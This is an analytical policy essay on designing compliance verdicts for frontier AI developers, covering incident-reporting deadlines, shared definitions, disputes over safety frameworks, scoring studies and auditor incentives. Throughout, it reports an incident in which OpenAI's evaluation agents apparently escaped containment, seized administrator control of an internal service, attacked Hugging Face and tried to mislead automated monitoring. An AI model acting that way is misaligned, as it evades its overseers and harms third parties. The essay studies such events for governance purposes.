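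A list limited to reportable incidents under SB 53 would thus omit an attack over which the state is suing. The publisher would need to explain the omission beside the empty cell, or readers would assume the developer had a clean record.

### When the clock starts

California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice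 that they can sign sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay by not reaching a conclusion. It also invites arguments about what the developer knew, and the July attack would have led to many of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the earlier signals. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced it the next day.

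If both laws had applied, the attack had qualified, and the reporting period had started on 20 July, the developer would have had until 23 July to report in New York and 4 August in California. If what responders found on 5 July had already been reportable, the deadlines would have been 8 July in New York, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems began, and 20 July in California, a week after it ended. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages to one another at the time, so the dispute would have been about whether on-call engineers' knowledge counts as the company's.

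A list that marks developers as "late" needs a rule for when to start counting. The fairest starting point is probably when responsible staff had the facts, because starting when executives understood them would reward a company for keeping its executives uninformed.

### Attempts at a common vocabulary

Several international bodies have tried to define shared terms. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. This definition sets no minimum number of victims. The OECD defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to the same kinds of harm.

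The OECD's incident monitor includes the July attack. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the attack as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and a disclaimer says that the monitor does not represent the OECD's official views. The classification is questionable, since critical infrastructure usually means something like a power grid or a hospital network, and a website for AI developers hardly fits. The attack might have qualified more easily as harm to property. Two assessors who share a definition but disagree about what counts as infrastructure will publish different lists. The AI Incident Database, a separate catalogue, also includes the attack and collects press reports about it.

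ISO and the IEC, which write international technical standards, published a vocabulary in 2022 (ISO/IEC 22989) that defines more basic terms, such as "AI system" and "machine learning", but doesn't set a threshold for catastrophe. Even "risk" has two meanings in official documents. ISO's guidance on managing AI risk defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A developer could honestly record a danger to people outside the company as a small risk in the ISO sense if it barely threatened the company's own objectives.

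The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio first published in 2025, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks include labour market disruption, a wide social effect that may not come from any one model. The EU uses the same phrase for dangers specific to the most capable models. Readers who know the EU's definition would therefore expect different things in a list's "systemic risk" column than readers who know the report's.

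Both U.S. state laws let officials accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of their own, provided the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. This could also lead to common terms, but there is still no comprehensive federal AI law.

### One definition or several

Morrison Foerster expects New York's alignment with California to ease compliance for developers that operate in both states. The states could also combine their incident counts, because they would be counting the same things. Alignment would greatly benefit a compliance list, because if a developer passed in one state and failed in the other, the results should reflect different behavior rather than different rules.

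However, when states copy a definition, they also copy any gaps in it. If Snow was right about California, the July attack would have gone unreported in New York and Illinois too. If one of the three states had used a broader term, that state would have had a right to a report.

Different purposes also need different thresholds. A report to the state takes little work, since it contains only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena therefore argue for a low threshold that covers unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, while keeping narrow terms for more burdensome disclosures. They point out that officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until they have the information a report would provide.

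California's SB 53 already defines "critical safety incident" differently for different purposes. In the part that protects employees who report wrongdoing, theft of a model's weights counts if it causes damage to property, even if nobody is hurt and the model is not a frontier model.

In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for "potential serious incidents", a new term it suggested for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The definition closely fits the July attack but not what responders found on 5 July, when the agents had compromised only OpenAI's own systems. The quoted sentence doesn't mention reporting what the monitoring finds.

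A broad definition of reportable incidents is a particular problem for public lists. Developers that monitor their models carefully will find more to report, so a broader definition makes a raw count of incidents a less useful measure of safety. Ranking developers by that count would penalize careful monitoring. Arnold and Llerena also warn that companies offering information voluntarily attract more scrutiny than uncooperative ones.

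The best compromise is probably for safety bodies to agree on a short set of questions about every event and record the answers in the same form. Each law or list could then apply its own definition and thresholds to those answers.

| Question | The July attack | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone die or suffer injury? | Nobody has reported it | California, New York, EU, OECD |
| How much property did victims lose? | A limited amount, on public accounts | California, New York, EU, OECD |
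| Did a model evade its developer's control? | Yes | California, New York |
| Did it try to deceive its developer? | It tried to mislead automated systems, and rarely people | California, New York |
| Did it enter a third party's systems? | Yes | California, if it adopts OpenAI's proposal |

If a legislature later lowered a threshold, the publisher could reclassify old events without investigating them again. The verdict should name the law and the date of the version applied, for example "not a critical safety incident (California, SB 53 as enacted in 2025)", so that nobody mistakes it for a finding that the event was harmless.

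## Turning a safety term into a pass or a fail

California and New York both expect a large frontier developer to follow its own frontier AI framework. Their laws define catastrophic risk, but the developer writes most of the promises a safety body would judge it by. In February 2026, a watchdog group and OpenAI disagreed about whether the company had kept one of those promises, and nobody has settled the question.

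### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two risk levels, High and Critical. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a release as High for cybersecurity. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model without safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The safeguards OpenAI listed for this model included automated monitoring and restricted access to its most advanced capabilities.

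Such measures mainly stop people from misusing a model. The dispute was about misalignment safeguards, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that a High rating required.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's answer. The company said the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found the model lacked that ability. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published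 with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous.

OpenAI's reading doesn't quite settle the matter in its favour. The company accepts that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project argues that these tests can't prove the model lacked the ability. The release could therefore get any of three verdicts.

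| How the publisher reads the promise | Proof it accepts that autonomy is absent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A High cyber rating is enough to require the safeguards | None needed | Non-compliant, if the safeguards were missing |
| The safeguards also require long-range autonomy | Proxy tests and expert judgement | Compliant |
| The safeguards also require long-range autonomy | A definitive test | Not shown |

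OpenAI seems to have applied different standards of proof to the two conditions. In its safety report, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated the model as High. It had no definitive evidence about autonomy either, but treated autonomy as absent. Each choice may be reasonable, but a safety term needs to specify what the developer must assume when it can't be sure.

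A publisher should also decide in advance how to read unclear promises. I think it should read them against the developer, as courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because otherwise developers would benefit from vague wording. It should judge a release by wording that the developer published beforehand. If a clarification issued with the model counted, a developer could win any dispute by reinterpreting its promise at release. But the publisher should describe a failure as a breach of the framework as the publisher reads it, and leave it to a court to decide whether OpenAI broke SB 53.

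### What California has done since

In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has apparently taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

The California Attorney General's office's public actions have concerned the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and then served a subpoena on OpenAI, and that his office is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with Californian law. In the state's November lawsuit, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what the Midas Project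 had alleged nine months earlier. But the complaint's heading doesn't cite SB 53.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

The attack weakened OpenAI's February defence as it applies to later models. The agents reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy, so on OpenAI's own reading those models should have had misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where those safeguards were. The attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

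The attack also started an argument over the word "Critical", the rating at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the attack, but conceded that the flaws might not have been severe enough. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but assessors could disagree about whether a hacking test counts as a general goal. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models met the standard.

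### Promises that developers write for themselves

Suppose one developer promises ten safeguards and keeps nine, while another promises two and keeps both. A list based only on whether developers follow their own frameworks will name the first as non-compliant and the second as compliant, though the first has more than four times as many safeguards. To avoid failing again, the first developer may promise only two safeguards the next year.

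Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would put a matching safeguard in place or pause. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that presents the Midas Project's evidence, reports that version 3.0 dropped the core commitment to pause in February 2026. If a model reached the threshold before its safeguards were ready and Anthropic carried on developing it, that would clearly have breached the old policy, but it might break no promise in the new one, and a compliance list would then record a pass.

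Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But a strict promise gives a developer a strong reason to find its model harmless, so dropping the promise could conceivably make its assessments more honest. Another remedy would be to keep the promise and let someone else measure the capability. That wouldn't answer the objection of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

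For SB 53, Anthropic chose a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of the policy. It published the framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. She expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is easy to comply with.

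Putting a number in a promise helps less if the developer can still choose which models it applies to. In August 2025 xAI's framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. It may have been more honest, but a score one point inside the limit resembles the Los Angeles restaurant scores that inspectors nudged up to exactly 90.

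Gallagher proposes taking the writing of standards away from developers. She points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, whose argument she reports, regards SB 53's openness as a strength because the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards. Tougher legal standards also cost money. When OpenAI asked California in August to require more monitoring and security during development, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost would fall hard on smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

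A private rater can avoid part of this argument by writing its own questions and putting them to every developer, whatever each has promised, without imposing any duty. Two groups of researchers have already done something similar, and their work shows the difficulties.

### From eight commitments to thirty indicators

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. One of the commitments is too vague for any company to fail it or be sure of having kept it. It reads in part, "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research".

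*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each with a yes-or-no answer. It takes the wording of each indicator from the commitments and then sets criteria for a yes. To pass "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and publish something showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which only Google and Inflection did.

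The researchers accepted only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. The whole team discussed the scores on which the two disagreed.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 53% in one version of the paper and 52% in the abstract published in the conference proceedings. The individual scores in the first version average 52.5%, so rounding may explain the difference.

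Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. The abstract gives the mean as 17%, but the body of the paper gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits the other results. If three companies met two indicators and the remaining two met one each, the total is 8 passes out of a possible 48, or 17%.

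The researchers gave a company a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence that it protected its weights, whether it had done nothing or had merely kept quiet. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a careful company might say little about security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points, but reply that companies that make such public promises should show how they keep them. They also note that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so some disclosure was evidently possible. This is a fair defence of the scores as a measure of openness, but a compliance list should give those eleven companies "not shown" rather than a fail.

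The opposite problem occurred with watermarking, the practice of marking AI-generated pictures and sound so that people can identify them. The average score was 92%, the highest for any commitment, but half of the companies passed because they didn't make models that produce pictures or sound. A company that earns the four watermarking points this way and nine points elsewhere scores 13 out of 30, or 43%. Without the four indicators that don't apply to it, it would score 9 out of 26, or 35%. A publisher therefore also needs a "not applicable" verdict.

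Some passes also required very little. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum to share information, because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Meta passed on protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them, though another team could reasonably have decided otherwise.

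The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the 480 cases before discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous, because two people who each passed half the indicators at random would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers were roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They differed on 117 cases, or about seven per company, while OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording, so a publisher could test its own terms the same way. Before it names anyone, it should rewrite any term that two assessors often disagree about.

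### Grading the promises themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what 12 companies had promised to do in their safety frameworks, and excluded everything else those companies had published. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions about them.

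One criterion, for instance, asks whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept. The company could express this as a number of deaths for biological risks, or as economic damage for cyberattacks. The researchers gave each answer one of seven scores, from 0% for a subject the framework doesn't mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. A bare acknowledgement earned 10%. This scale keeps information that a yes or no would discard, but it adds boundaries that people can dispute. Stelling and colleagues admit that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp.

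Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. That may be the more useful comparison, since at least one company has already made each of those promises.

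Stelling and colleagues scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". They found such noncommittal wording in most of the frameworks, often on decisions as important as whether to pause development. This matters for compliance lists because a developer can't break a promise that it "may consider" pausing, so an assessor who checked only for breaches would pass that developer every year.

Grading promises in this way partly solves the problem of developers writing their own terms, because a developer that weakens its framework loses marks. But a grade applies only to the version that the assessors read. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic had replaced that version by December 2026, so the grade does not apply to the policy in force at that date.

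The scores don't show whether a developer's promises are good or whether it keeps them. A framework can earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. Nothing suggests that they favoured G42, and they published their reasons for every score, but a publisher that advises developers should expect those with poor results to raise its advisory work as an objection.

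### Why the two studies disagree

Eight developers appear in both studies.

| Developer | White House commitments | Rank among the eight | Safety frameworks | Rank among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 1 | 33% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 | 34% | 1 |
| Google | 77% | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 4 | 18% | 5= |
| Amazon | 67% | 5= | 18% | 5= |
| Meta | 67% | 5= | 21% | 3 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 7 | 16% | 7 |
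| Cohere | 43% | 8 | 8% | 8 |

The two rankings are quite similar, with only Meta moving by more than one place, but the scores are very different. With a pass mark of 50%, seven of the eight developers would pass on the White House commitments and none would pass on their frameworks. This difference would matter little in a published ranking, but it would change nearly every entry on a list of passes and fails.

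The economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon studied a similar problem in ratings of companies' sustainability, where one rater may place a company among the best and another place it among the worst. They divided the disagreement into three causes. Raters may cover different subjects (scope), judge the same subject by different evidence (measurement), or attach different importance to each subject (weight). The same division works reasonably well for safety terms.

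Scope explains much of the difference in levels. The White House commitments include watermarking and educating students. Many companies score well on these, but they have little to do with a framework for catastrophic risk. The frameworks study covers subjects such as internal audit, on which seven of its 12 companies scored zero. Scope also accounts for Microsoft's position. Microsoft scored only 7% for identifying risks, which the White House commitments barely cover. Leaving that area out and averaging the other three moves Microsoft from joint fifth to third.

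Where the two studies cover the same subjects, such as testing models and protecting weights, the way each measures them affects the results. Wang and colleagues counted any suitable document in which a company described what it did, while Stelling and colleagues counted only commitments in the company's framework. Google does worse under the second method because its framework relies heavily on discretionary phrases. Meta does better because its framework explains in some detail how it models risks and monitors models after release. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI Lab Watch, a rater that considers a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

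Changing the weights can reorder developers with similar scores. Meta beats Google by less than one point when the four areas of the frameworks study count equally. If treating risks counted for 40% and each of the other areas for 20%, Google would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on its high score for governance. If governance counted for 10% and each of the other areas for 30%, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 31%. None of these weightings is obviously wrong, so a developer that loses by a point or two has a reasonable complaint.

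A few differences don't fit under any of the three headings. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and some of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read came out later, so part of the gap may reflect real changes in what developers did. The disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex is almost entirely about measurement, because both sides judged the same promise about the same model but differed over what the promise meant and what evidence would satisfy it.

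A publisher that gives a separate verdict on each term doesn't have to choose weights, and readers can see what the verdicts cover. The remaining problem is measurement, which the publisher can improve by writing better terms.

### Rewriting a vague term

Google's framework commits it to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

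When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later added that it had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after Deep Think came out, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. An outsider can't tell whether Google kept its promise, because the framework doesn't define "material". Google may well have complied, since it says it did run more evaluations.

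A testable safety term might read: "If a new or changed model or mode fails at least a third fewer tasks than the last evaluated version on any benchmark the publisher names, the developer publishes the results of safety evaluations of it before any customer can use it."

| Part of the term | Google's wording, as Gallagher reports it | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A model update | Any new or changed model or mode that customers can use |
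| Threshold | A "material" increase | At least a third fewer failed tasks on a named benchmark |
| Evidence | Evaluations, which outsiders may not see | Published results for the version on sale |
| Date | Not clear | Before the first customer can use it |

Deep Think would have crossed the threshold easily, because the failure rate fell from 68.9% to 15.4%, a drop of 78%. According to Gallagher, Google had published no evaluation of the new version by 12 February, so the verdict would have been a fail, whichever model was running underneath. Recording that fail now would be unfair, because Google never agreed to this term and nobody had announced it. The publisher should name the benchmarks in advance and apply the term only to later releases.

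The threshold counts failures instead of percentage points because a model that already scores 95% can't gain ten points but can still halve its failures. Each new version has to be compared with the last version the developer evaluated, not the last one it released. Otherwise a developer could split a big improvement into small releases, each with 20% fewer failures than the one before, and never reach the threshold. Compared with the last evaluated version, the second of those releases has 36% fewer failures, which triggers the duty.

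The figure of a third is a guess, and a publisher should try several figures on past releases before choosing one. Chance is also a problem on a benchmark where models already score close to 100%. If a model fails five tasks out of 100 and its successor fails three, the failure rate has dropped by 40%, but the difference could easily be luck. The publisher should replace a benchmark before scores get that high.

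## Gathering and checking the evidence

After writing a testable term, a publisher has to find out whether each developer meets it. Suppose the term is "the developer tests every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before any customer can use it". The publisher could ask the developer, read what the developer has published, rely on an outside auditor who has seen the developer's records, or run its own tests on the model.

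| Source of evidence | What it could prove about this term | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement | The developer claims to have run the test | Almost nothing | The developer may be vague, mistaken or lying |
| Published documents | The developer published a result for this model by a certain date | Time spent reading | A developer may test without publishing, or publish only its good results |
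| An outside audit | The company's records show a test before release | Weeks of skilled work and access to confidential records | An auditor who wants to be hired again may be lenient |
| The safety body's own tests | The model can carry out particular attacks | Experts, computing and new tests for each generation of models | A pass covers only the attacks that the testers tried, on one version |

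The publisher needs an audit to check terms about a developer's conduct and its own tests to check terms about how a model behaves. Both are expensive, but both are necessary, because testing a model won't reveal whether its developer tested it before release, and a developer can follow all its own procedures and still release a dangerous model.

### Statements and published documents

A developer's statement is more credible where lying is illegal. New York bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that makes up a test's date and result risks a lawsuit. The publisher should therefore ask for the model's name, the date and the result, because a developer can say it "takes testing seriously" without taking that risk.

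Published documents are better because readers can check the publisher's verdict against them. But developers may publish very little. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results from nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that model, and only nine had one by launch.

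SemiAnalysis counted results on subjects such as toxicity, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but not general claims that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe. For 813 releases it found no safety disclosure at all. The other 13 presumably came with claims too general to count.

These figures measure disclosure, so a developer that tested every model thoroughly but kept the results private would score zero, as would one that tested nothing. A compliance list based on this evidence should therefore say "no published result found" rather than "not tested". The figures also don't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, since SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for the United States. They don't show that anyone broke a rule either. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications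 and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

Counting releases also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. A developer that published a full report on its best model and nothing on nine small variants would score 10%. SemiAnalysis also has a narrower finding that avoids this problem: no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

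When about 95% of releases come with no safety disclosure, buyers can't infer much about any one release from the lack of one. This is another reason to list the developers that ignored a direct question.

### What public documents leave out

Developers mostly publish safety documents when they release a model, but they may already have been using it internally for months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. If such a model were compromised, it could poison the training data for the company's next model.

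California's SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries to the state, normally every quarter, of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use their models, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose.

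Developers' public remarks about using their own models to build AI can be very short. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug Codex's own training. Anthropic said that staff had widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of its development. A reader can't tell from either remark how long the models worked without a person steering them, or what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviewed. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report both, along with whether they have deliberately tried to get a model past their own monitoring.

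Full disclosure could help attackers and reveal research plans to competitors, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

Outsiders with that kind of access have found problems that no one could have found by reading public documents. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. But a publisher can't learn anything from these reviews about developers that refuse to let outsiders in, and the developers that allow it may be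 more careful than the rest.

### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a failure may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. A company can also shop around for an auditor who will pass it. These incentives can bias the result even without bribery, because people find it hard to stay impartial when their income depends on a client.

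Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits, and the plants hired the auditors themselves. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

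Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently did not take all the readings they reported.

### The Gujarat experiment

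The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, without warning the plant.
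- In the second year, they paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers, but 59% of the re-checks exceeded it. They had reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, but only 19% of the re-checks fell there. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the re-checks.

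The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. It came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The threat of those penalties was credible because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

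The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants could cut their pollution a lot and still exceed them. Auditors reported 83% of readings as compliant under the old system and about 68% under the new one. A public list of passes and fails would have made the better-audited plants look worse, even as they polluted less. A publisher that switches from AI developers' own claims to proper audits should warn readers that more developers will probably fail at first.

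Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change mattered. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-checks alone, for example, would do little if a lenient auditor could still win more clients. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. An AI auditor will often have to judge whether a safeguard is adequate, which is harder to re-check than the amount of soot in a chimney.

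### How the new audit rules compare

Among US states, Illinois has gone furthest on independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Public Act 104-0538) requires every large frontier developer to have one each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California's and New York's frontier laws don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

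In Illinois, developers must give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send the report to the state. The published report will be useful to anyone compiling a list. It must cover departures from the requirements, internal controls and conflicts of interest, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

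The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor can still hope a clean report will get it hired again next year.

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed starting yearly audits in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law left out the audits. In September 2026, the state instead enacted two laws about the auditors.

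The first, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work, but they may accept reasonable payment from the company they audit. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with that company for a year after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit. The state will publish the auditors' details, but the audit report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

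AB 1405 requires auditors to list any material gaps in the evidence they saw. A publisher that obtains the audit report can use that list to decide which terms to mark "not shown". But registering auditors and threatening to remove them closely resembles the certification rules that failed to keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Hiring one is voluntary, as *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, notes. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows the assessed company to pay "reasonable market rates", provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Gujarat shows why a market rate is poor protection, since the rate there was too low to pay for a real audit. The organisations must report each year on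 their methods and on changes in their funding or governance, but not on what they found at each developer.

New York State chose the evaluator by setting up the centre at Binghamton University. Donations to the centre may make it less dependent on fees from developers, although a reader would want to know who the donors are. The Paypers does not say who will pay for each evaluation or whether the centre will publish its results.

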